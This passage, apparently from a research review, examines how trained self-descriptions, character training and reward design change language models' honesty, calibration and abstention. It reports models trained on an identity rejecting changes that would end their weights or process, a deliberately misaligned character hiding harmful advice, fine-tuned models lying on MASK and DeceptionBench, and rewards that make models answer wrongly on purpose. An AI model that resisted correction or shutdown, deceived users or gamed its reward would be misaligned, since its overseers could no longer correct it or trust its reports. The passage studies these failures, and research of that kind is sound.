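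A model could also learn its own track record, for instance that it often gets questions about minor chess tournaments wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that such records help predict whether a model's answers are correct, but that a different model can learn from them. They trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models. The trained Qwen model predicted each model's correctness better than a separate predictor trained on that model alone, by 0.041 in AUROC on average. They also used it to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept, with a 5% limit on errors, and could accept 30% more answers than when they used Llama's own output probabilities. This required no change to Llama's self-concept, and the Qwen model is about a ninth of Llama's size.

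## Experiments that train a self-description or a character

A role assigned in a prompt affects a model only while that prompt is in its context. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a self-description or character learned in training can shape its answers even when no role is assigned. Fine-tuning is therefore much closer than prompting to how developers give an assistant a stable identity. Its results are also harder to interpret, because the same examples can teach a model a style, a set of facts and a habit of answering or declining.

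### Training a model on what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho trained language models on statements about what the models are and tried to keep everything else out of the training data. For each of five self-conceptions, they prepared a set of 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model answers. In the weights set, for example, the model answers that it is its weight file and that it ends when no copy of those parameters exists. Another language model checked that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment, or claimed that the model was conscious. Hao and Ho fine-tuned each of five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, separately on each set, producing 25 models.

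They then asked each model whether it would approve a change to its own deployment. Each change would end one of the five things a model might identify with. The table shows how often the models rejected the change, averaged over the five base models.

| What the change ends | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained to identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
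| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

These averages come from the rates the paper gives for each model, and they don't match its summary. The summary reports rises over the untrained models of 45 points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Those figures are close to the gaps between the last two columns, so they seem to compare trained models with each other. Training clearly raised rejection above the untrained models' rates for three of the self-conceptions. It made no difference for goals, and rejection fell slightly for preferences, which the untrained models already protected almost every time. The baseline is also weak for gpt-oss-120b, which often refused to decide before training. Only 9 of its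 64 answers about replacing its parameters gave a decision.

The comparison between trained models is still informative because they all had the same amount and kind of training. The description of "I" in the dialogues changed which alterations a model would accept. A second test gave a similar result. When the models could carry only some parts of their set-up over to a new deployment, those trained to identify with their weights ranked the exact parameters first in 90% of answers, compared with 5% for the untrained models.

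Training also changed how the models answered a question about what they are. Hao and Ho described an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was the model itself. Untrained models said yes less than 1% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights said yes 70% of the time, and those trained to identify with their preferences 83%. Models trained to identify with a single running process never did. Average approval of a proposal to copy the model rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for every self-conception except the running process. Four of the base models had approval rates of 3% or less before training, and these mostly rose steeply, while Gemma's fell from 69% to 12% or less.

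Hao and Ho also describe an earlier experiment by Chua, Betley and colleagues, *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), which trained various models to claim that they are conscious. Those models then expressed related preferences about shutdown, the deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Hao and Ho changed what the self was supposed to be rather than what the models said about it. Both kinds of training affected choices that the training examples never mentioned.

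So a short self-description can change a model's conduct, at least in hypothetical choices. This is not yet evidence about knowledge, because Hao and Ho's paper doesn't measure accuracy, calibration or abstention in its main tests or its appendices. If anything, the results give reason to distrust what models say about themselves. The same base model learned each of five incompatible accounts of what it is after equal amounts of training, so how confidently it gives one of them mostly reflects which dialogues it was trained on.

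A sixth self-conception, which Hao and Ho report only in an appendix, may have more to do with honesty. It identifies the model with its weights plus the tools, access and memory it acts through. A model with this view could reasonably count a fact it can look up among the things it knows, while a model that identifies only with its weights could not. An experiment could give both models a search tool and compare how often they say "I don't know" before using it.

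### How Open Character Training works

Character training usually aims at traits such as warmth or curiosity, and companies publish few details of how they do it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a version that anyone can use. They trained eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

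The process starts with a constitution, which here means about ten handwritten statements in the first person. Next comes preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts in its usual way. A method called direct preference optimization then trains the small model to favour the in-character answers by minimising

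$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the in-character answer and $y_r$ is the ordinary one. The model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before training. The constant $\beta$, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how closely $\pi$ must stay to $\pi_0$. As in the abstention formula, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the in-character answer becomes more probable relative to the ordinary one.

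In the last step, the model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 answers to ten prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, for example by writing a long biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version. It also has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

Maiya and colleagues call these texts introspective, but the model must invent much of their content. One request asks for a detailed and specific account of how the model's beliefs changed during training, and another for its personal backstory. A language model has no record of its training to consult. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training on such texts may make a character more stable, but it also rewards fluent, confident claims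 about the self that have no basis. Whether this makes a model more likely to invent other things is an open question.

The character does become more stable. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued when the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the character from the second reply. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 after the full process and 0.79 without the self-written data. Maiya and colleagues also told models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. On average, trained models kept their character better than models given one only by a system prompt. A change in the trained models' stated confidence would therefore be harder to dismiss as acting than a change under a prompted role.

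### What the benchmarks show about truthfulness

Maiya and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on three of the eleven characters. The flourishing character puts humanity's interests first and tells people hard truths, the loving one is gentle and supportive, and the misaligned one hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding replies. One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception. The scores are percentages, with standard errors of 1.1 or 1.2 points.

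| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Both well-meaning characters lowered Qwen's score by about 7 points, roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so the paper's conclusion that only the misaligned character caused notable losses is too generous. A character whose constitution emphasises candour made Qwen worse at choosing truths over popular errors and brought no clear gain in the other two models.

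The misaligned Qwen model's TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points, but its score on MMLU exam questions hardly moved (74.1% before training and 73.5% after). The training seems to have changed which answers Qwen favoured on questions about misconceptions without removing much of its knowledge. But in Llama, the same character lowered the MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%.

### Characters that would suit a calibration test

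These benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model cannot abstain. Maiya and colleagues did not measure any character's calibration or abstention before and after training. But they released the trained models, and some of the characters they left out of the benchmarks are well suited to such a test.

One of them, the remorseful character, has a constitution that makes the model apologise constantly, play down its abilities and openly admit to being unsure. When asked which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, the trained Llama model called itself unqualified to decide, named five people anyway and then offered to try again. In this example the character changed the wording of the answer and added doubt that wasn't useful, because the question has no wrong answer.

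A timid character could even look better calibrated without its stated confidence being any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose remorse made Version A state 40% confidence every time instead of 90%. Since it gets 60 of 100 questions right, its expected calibration error would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5. Under the constitution, the character also apologizes heavily after mild criticism, so a remorseful model would probably retract many correct answers when a user objected.

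The impulsive character should err in the other direction, toward overconfidence. According to its constitution, it jumps to conclusions but often corrects itself after reflection. A model that learned both habits might be overconfident at first and still acknowledge more of its errors later, so it makes sense to measure initial confidence and error acknowledgment separately.

The most useful comparison is between the nonchalant and remorseful characters. Both readily admit uncertainty, but the nonchalant one does so calmly and treats mistakes as minor. If fear of failing interferes with good judgment in models, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests it does in people, the nonchalant model should be better than the remorseful one at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A higher number of admissions would be little evidence of this, because both characters' constitutions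 contain direct instructions to admit uncertainty. A difference in AUROC would be harder to explain as obedience, because neither constitution specifies which questions deserve doubt.

Training a model to play a character can affect how it reports its knowledge, even when the character has no stated attitude to knowledge. Before character training, Llama estimated the population of the United States at about 332 million as of its 2023 knowledge cutoff. After training as a poetic character, it wrote that the number was "currently standing at approximately 334 million" and left out the cutoff. Maiya and colleagues chose this single answer to illustrate style, but it gives experimenters a reason to check whether character training removes the caveats that earlier training put in.

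### Trained characters and false beliefs

Training a model to play a character with false beliefs could change what the model treats as true or only what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with fifteen characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

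They trained the characters into Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in two ways, by ordinary persona fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character and by Open Character Training with a constitution for each historical figure. To test how firmly a model held a belief, they placed a false claim in the model's own turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's response defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the response was consistent with it. The table gives the results for Llama.

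| Training | Defends the character's false beliefs | Defends false claims the character would reject | Reasons from the character's false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 0.5% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 13.5% | 70.1% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would also have believed. It could therefore still tell its true claims from its false ones fairly well when a user objected, even while speaking as Darwin or Curie. It often retracted the false claim without leaving the role. Open Character Training made the same base model defend most of the character's false beliefs. The effect was smaller in Qwen, which defended 17.3% of these beliefs after persona fine-tuning and 41.6% after Open Character Training.

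A model trained to be a historical figure may also deny facts the figure could not have known. After Open Character Training, Llama denied true modern claims 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and scaled its output so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Persona fine-tuning moved the character's false beliefs only 0.05 towards the true end. For Open Character Training the paper gives a shift of 0.124, but this is how much more the character's false beliefs moved than false claims the character would reject. The result also depends heavily on the method. At a later layer, the shift was 0.201 with a probe trained on the new model, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 with the original probe after recalibration.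 All of these shifts are positive, so character training probably did change what the model represents as true, but it is hard to say by how much.

The probe's scores also correlated weakly (0.21) with whether the persona fine-tuned models defended a statement. These models defended statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean about 7% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. This suggests that a model's internal representation of what is true still affects whether it takes a claim back, even when it is playing a persona.

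### Why the defence of false beliefs is hard to interpret

The rise from 14% to 62% is the clearest sign so far that character training can make a model defend errors. Several features of the experiment affect how far this result applies to an ordinary assistant.

The training was meant to give the characters these beliefs, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, so a high rate of defence partly shows that it worked. A developer's assistant isn't meant to hold a set of false beliefs, and its ordinary errors are closer to the false claims that the character would reject. The rate of defence for those claims rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, which could mean that the training also made the models somewhat more likely to defend claims in general. The paper gives no matching figure for true statements after Open Character Training, so we can't tell whether the models also became better at defending correct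 claims.

The experimenters also wrote the claims into the models' replies, and the models might never have made those claims on their own. Tsui found that models correct fewer errors in their own replies than in a user's message, so every model would probably correct these claims more often if a user quoted them.

Both kinds of trained model still had the character's system prompt during the test. Darwin's prompt tells the model never to break character and never to mention that it is an AI. The results therefore combine the effects of training and instruction, and do not show what the trained models would say by default. Testing them without the prompt would be closer to the case of an assistant whose developer has trained its character into the weights.

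The amount of training differed too, because Open Character Training has two stages and uses much more text than 300 answers. A control experiment makes it unlikely that quantity alone explains the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's answers in ordinary fine-tuning, it defended only 3.3% of her false beliefs. However, the control used one character and a much lower learning rate.

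What the training rewarded may matter more than the amount of training. Preference training makes the model's ordinary answers less likely. When a prompt touches on science, the ordinary answer may well be modern and correct, and the in-character answer outdated. Open Character Training may therefore have directly trained the models to favor the character's errors over their own correct answers. If so, the result is equally consistent with the view that honesty depends on what training rewards and the view that models take on a whole character.

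Comparing characters with different traits could help separate these explanations. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest, careful with speculation and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. If a character's modesty affects how a model treats its mistakes, the modest characters should give up false claims more readily than the assertive ones after the same training. Sturgeon and colleagues report averages over all fifteen characters, but their data could be used to check this.

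### Training on bad advice

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere, as happened with the model trained to write insecure code. If training selects a whole character, such a model should also become less honest about what it knows.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared their historical characters with models trained on bad medical advice. The Llama version gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but when challenged it defended 56% of false statements and 35% of true ones. The original model defended true statements more often than false ones. For a user, the misaligned model's persistence would therefore be a sign that it was wrong. The models also defended false claims about ordinary facts, so the change was not limited to medicine or harmful subjects. On the probe's scale, false statements that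 denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty more directly. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or mistaken medical advice, and compared them with models trained on correct answers in the same subject. In MASK, one of the tests they used, researchers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its belief, even if that belief is false. This separates lying from ignorance, which most tests of factual accuracy can't do.

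On one part of MASK, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 ordinary instructions, it scored 62.8. Mixing in about 100 mistaken medical answers, 1% of that number, lowered the score to 50.4, and mixing in 30% lowered it to 35.8. The 100 wrong answers more likely changed how the model used its knowledge, as the argument from character predicts, since so few could hardly have replaced much of what it had learned about medicine.

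Other results are harder to interpret. On the part of MASK that tests whether a model will write disinformation, Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 44.1 to 98.4 after training on badly mistaken medical advice. A model can avoid contradicting itself by having confused or false beliefs, so the higher score may not mean that the training made Qwen more honest. On a third part, about statistics, Qwen's score fell from 50.0 to 14.6 after training on correct medical answers and to 9.4 after training on mistaken ones. Most of the drop was therefore a side effect of fine-tuning itself, though without the comparison models it would have looked like strong evidence for a dishonest character.

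Hu and colleagues also asked questions that have no answer and recorded how often the models admitted that they didn't know. This is the measurement closest to honesty about knowledge. They conclude that bad training data easily makes models stop admitting ignorance, but they show the results only in charts. The test also doesn't measure the opposite error, which is declining questions the models could have answered.

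The drop in admissions of ignorance has a simpler explanation than a change of character. A set of wrong but definite answers contains few examples of an assistant saying "I don't know", so a model can learn from it to answer every question. An experiment could rule this out by adding some well-placed admissions of ignorance to the bad advice. If the model still became less willing to admit ignorance, a change of character would be a much better explanation.

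In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had language models play the users of an AI therapist, and trained Llama on the conversations these users rated most highly. On another test, DeceptionBench, the trained model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases when none of the users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were. The increase at 10% is small for a test of about 180 cases, but the overall rise suggests that training a model to satisfy people can make it less honest even when no one gives it false facts.

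### Warmth and factual errors

Developers want models to be warm, so training for warmth is a fairer test of whether good traits come together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

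The warm models made more errors in every subject. The table shows the estimated increase in error rate, averaged over models and subjects. The estimates come from separate regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 points |
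| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract reports error-rate increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average of 7 points for a plain question. Still, 7 points is a large increase, because the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The increase is also larger when errors are most likely to hurt someone, such as when a sad user has a mistaken belief about medicine and especially needs a reliable correction.

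The controls are unusually thorough. Warmth training hardly changed scores on MMLU or school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not just weakened their safeguards. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a 7.0-point increase in errors. As the most useful control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were nearly always lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' additional errors.

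A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on those two models. When the user stated a false belief, the prompt raised the error rate by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 points for Llama 70B. Earlier experiments with roles in prompts found little effect on accuracy, but they used exam questions, in which no user expressed emotion or stated a false belief.

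These results count against the view that only knowledge and rewards matter. The models seem to have kept their knowledge, since MMLU scores held up in four of the five. The rewritten replies were supposed to keep the original content, so the training did not openly reward false answers either. Changing the models' manner was apparently enough to change what they told people. However, making the replies warmer may also have softened their corrections. In that case the models were trained on examples of an assistant disagreeing less, which would fit the simpler view. Comparing how often the original, warm and cold training replies contradict the user would settle this.

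These results suggest that training a model to have a good character will not necessarily make it honest. Traits seem to come in groups that reflect how people behave, and warm people often tell comforting untruths. Anthropic's constitution asks for both warmth and honesty, which may prevent the problem, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this by training a character that was both warm and candid.

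The experiments measured error rates, which don't show whether the warm models became less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones or kept that ability but didn't express it in their replies. Comparing internal confidence in the warm and original models would distinguish these cases.

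## Experiments that train calibration and admission of error directly

When character training changes a model's honesty, the change is usually a side effect. Developers can also train honesty directly, by rewarding a model for expressing doubt when it is warranted or by giving it examples of truthfully admitting errors. If this works without changing how the model describes itself, then a model doesn't need a new identity to be honest about what it knows, though a new identity might still affect how broadly that honesty generalizes.

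### Paying for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this proposal into a training reward, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its average score for answering is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t) = (p-t)/(1-t)$. This is higher than the score for "I don't know" only when $p > t$.

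With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right scores an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ by answering, so it should answer. At a chance of 0.6 it would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain, even though its answer is more likely right than wrong. Many developers use a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 0.5, so a model trained on it scores higher on average by answering a question it would get right 55% of the time than by abstaining.

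Even when a reward's optimum is the right behavior, training may not reach it. Wu and colleagues drew a new threshold for each training question and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. Their model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, abstained at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It also abstained too often at a threshold of $t = 0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

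In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a worse failure with an equivalent reward, which gave 1 point for success, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. (Subtracting $c$ from each and dividing by $1-c$ gives the reward above, with $t = c$.) With $c = 0.4$, a standard training method led a small Qwen3 model to abstain on every training problem. Reinforcement learning compares answers the model has sampled, and a model that nearly always abstains rarely samples a right answer to learn from. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, a weak model's attempts at a question are often all wrong answers or abstentions, so abstaining earns the most.

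The remedy that Arora and colleagues propose, called GracefulRL, has the model maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is its probability of success on a problem and $p_E$ its probability of error. The logarithm of $p_S$ falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the pressure to solve problems doesn't fade when the model starts abstaining. The objective also has a softer threshold. If the model's chance of being right when it answers a given problem is fixed at $p$, the best policy is always to answer when $p$ is at least $c$, and otherwise to answer with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$. For $c = 0.75$ and $p = 0.6$, it should answer 62.5% of the time, where the original reward would have it always abstain.

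Arora and colleagues trained each model at five values of $c$ at once and tied each value to an instruction. The most careful instruction was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for schools, the 4-billion-parameter model made errors on 79.1% of problems under the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% under the most careful one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. This is one of the best results for direct training, but at least a third of the answers the model gave under the careful instruction were still wrong, because it solved at most 20.9% of the problems under the optimistic instruction and therefore at most 17.8% under the careful one.

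When Xiong and colleagues told an earlier model that it was "a cautious GPT", its calibration hardly changed. Very similar instructions had a large effect in this experiment because training had rewarded the model for acting on them. A description of a careful character may do little until the model is trained to use it when deciding whether to answer.

All the training problems were mathematical, but the model's tendency to abstain partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography, the F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590.

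Rewarding caution can even help a model succeed. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a model that earned half a point for stopping safely before finishing the game solved 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%. When it earned a reward only for solving the board, it solved 67.4% and hit a mine on 17.0%. Most of these mine hits came late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward.

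### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence $q$. A right answer then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. For a model with chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

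$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The average reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When $q = p$, it equals $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Version A from the earlier example, which is right 60% of the time and always states 90% confidence, would earn 0.27 points per question. Stating 60% every time would raise this to 0.36. Version B, if it answered everything but stated 79% on the questions it does better on and 17% on the rest, would earn 0.44. The reward therefore favours discrimination as well as calibration.

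Wu and colleagues showed that this reward and the abstention reward are closely related. Suppose a model states confidence $q$, and we treat it as answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above. Weight the abstention reward at each threshold by $2(1-t)$ and add it up. A right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$, exactly as in the reward of Damani and colleagues. A model trained this way learns about all thresholds at once, which may be why it worked where drawing one threshold per question failed.

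Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the confidence term, either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested each model on the subject it was trained on and on several sets of questions outside it.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
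| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

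The confidence term barely reduced accuracy on the training subject and greatly improved calibration. It also raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from chance to 0.69, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. Calibration improved less on other subjects, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at more than 20 points. Training for correctness alone made calibration on those subjects worse than before training, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

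The experiment started from a pretrained model that had not yet gone through assistant training, so these gains can't have required a settled Assistant persona. A proponent of the persona selection view could reply that the reward itself selected a careful character. The experiment can't rule that out, but it does show that the developer doesn't have to describe such a character to get these gains.

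Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty improved calibration much less than adding the confidence term to its reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the HotpotQA model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an ECE of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip that analysis.

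Later experiments confirmed the gains on other tasks. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train a model on factual questions. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Under this scoring, the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from formatting, since the share of responses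 with a proper final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Wu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. Its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.902, compared with 0.786 after training for correctness alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems, against 39.5% for the small model, but its AUROC was only 0.706. GPT-5 had no such training for this test, so the comparison mainly shows that a model can solve many more problems than another and still be worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

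The small model then answered factual questions from SimpleQA, a kind it had not trained on. It got only 5.8% right, but its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, which means it had become better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. It still stated far too much confidence in them. Its calibration error was 0.459, close to the 0.451 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but clearly worse than the 0.307 of xAI's Grok 4, although the paper's abstract describes its calibration as on par with both.

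The part of the system that judges confidence can be separate from the model that talks to users. Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The critic has no persona and does not describe itself. On the hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that the critic's predictions had an AUROC of 0.881 and a calibration error of 0.061, a lower error than that of any confidence score the trained models stated.

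### False modesty from a badly designed reward

Rewards can also teach a model to seem humble at the user's expense. If the reward includes only the Brier score, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that adding a point for right answers doesn't always prevent this. If $k$ is the weight on the Brier score, an honest model earns on average

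$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$, this is $p^2$, which is never negative. With $k = 2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero, so with $k = 2$ the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever $p$ is below one half.

Tan and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the source paragraphs. The table gives the model's accuracy.

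| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score roughly halved the number of hard questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell to about zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so the size of the effect is difficult to predict. Some of the lost answers became responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The model was declining questions it could sometimes have answered because the reward favoured doing so, so the increase in admissions of ignorance is not evidence of a more modest character.

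The choice of reward can also make a model more or less confident. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards that a model maximizes by reporting its confidence honestly, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In most of their experiments, models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily ended up less confident relative to their accuracy. A model's low confidence therefore needn't come from a timid self-concept.

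*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels the model actually tries, so the model's starting habits limit what the reward can achieve. If a model always states between 90% and 100%, training can't reinforce an answer of 40%, even when 40% would score higher. The paper therefore fine-tunes the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. Identity could have some effect here, since training a character that readily admits doubt might also widen the range, but examples with suitable numbers are more direct.

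Restoring lost honesty can take very little training. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that models that began to invent answers after fine-tuning on HotpotQA became sharply more honest again after 60 training steps on examples of admitting ignorance. Sixty steps could hardly have taught them the limits of their knowledge from scratch, so they probably still had a signal of what they didn't know and had lost only the habit of expressing doubt.

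### Admissions that nothing rewards

Many developers reward a model for solving a problem and ignore what it says when it fails. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects admissions of failure. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must reach a target using four given numbers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model to report failed attempts, then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. They repeated the reward training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the puzzle order and the random choices in sampling.

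The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average rate of admission hardly changed, from 68% before training to 63% after, so the training didn't consistently make the models less honest, but it did make them differ widely from one another. In another experiment, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, moved the rate of admission between 19% and 85%.

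The same is true of behaviours other than admitting failure. Feng and colleagues also taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it, and its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a label in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A behaviour persists better if training specifies exactly when it should occur. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts also made admissions more consistent, but it made the small models somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

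These results are a serious warning for research on identity. If an experimenter trains one model with a new character and another without it, and the second admits failure 40 points less often, the difference could be entirely due to chance. Large models may be steadier, since most of the puzzles were given to very small ones, though a version with 32 billion parameters also varied in its problem-solving. A convincing comparison still needs several training runs for each character.

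### Confessions

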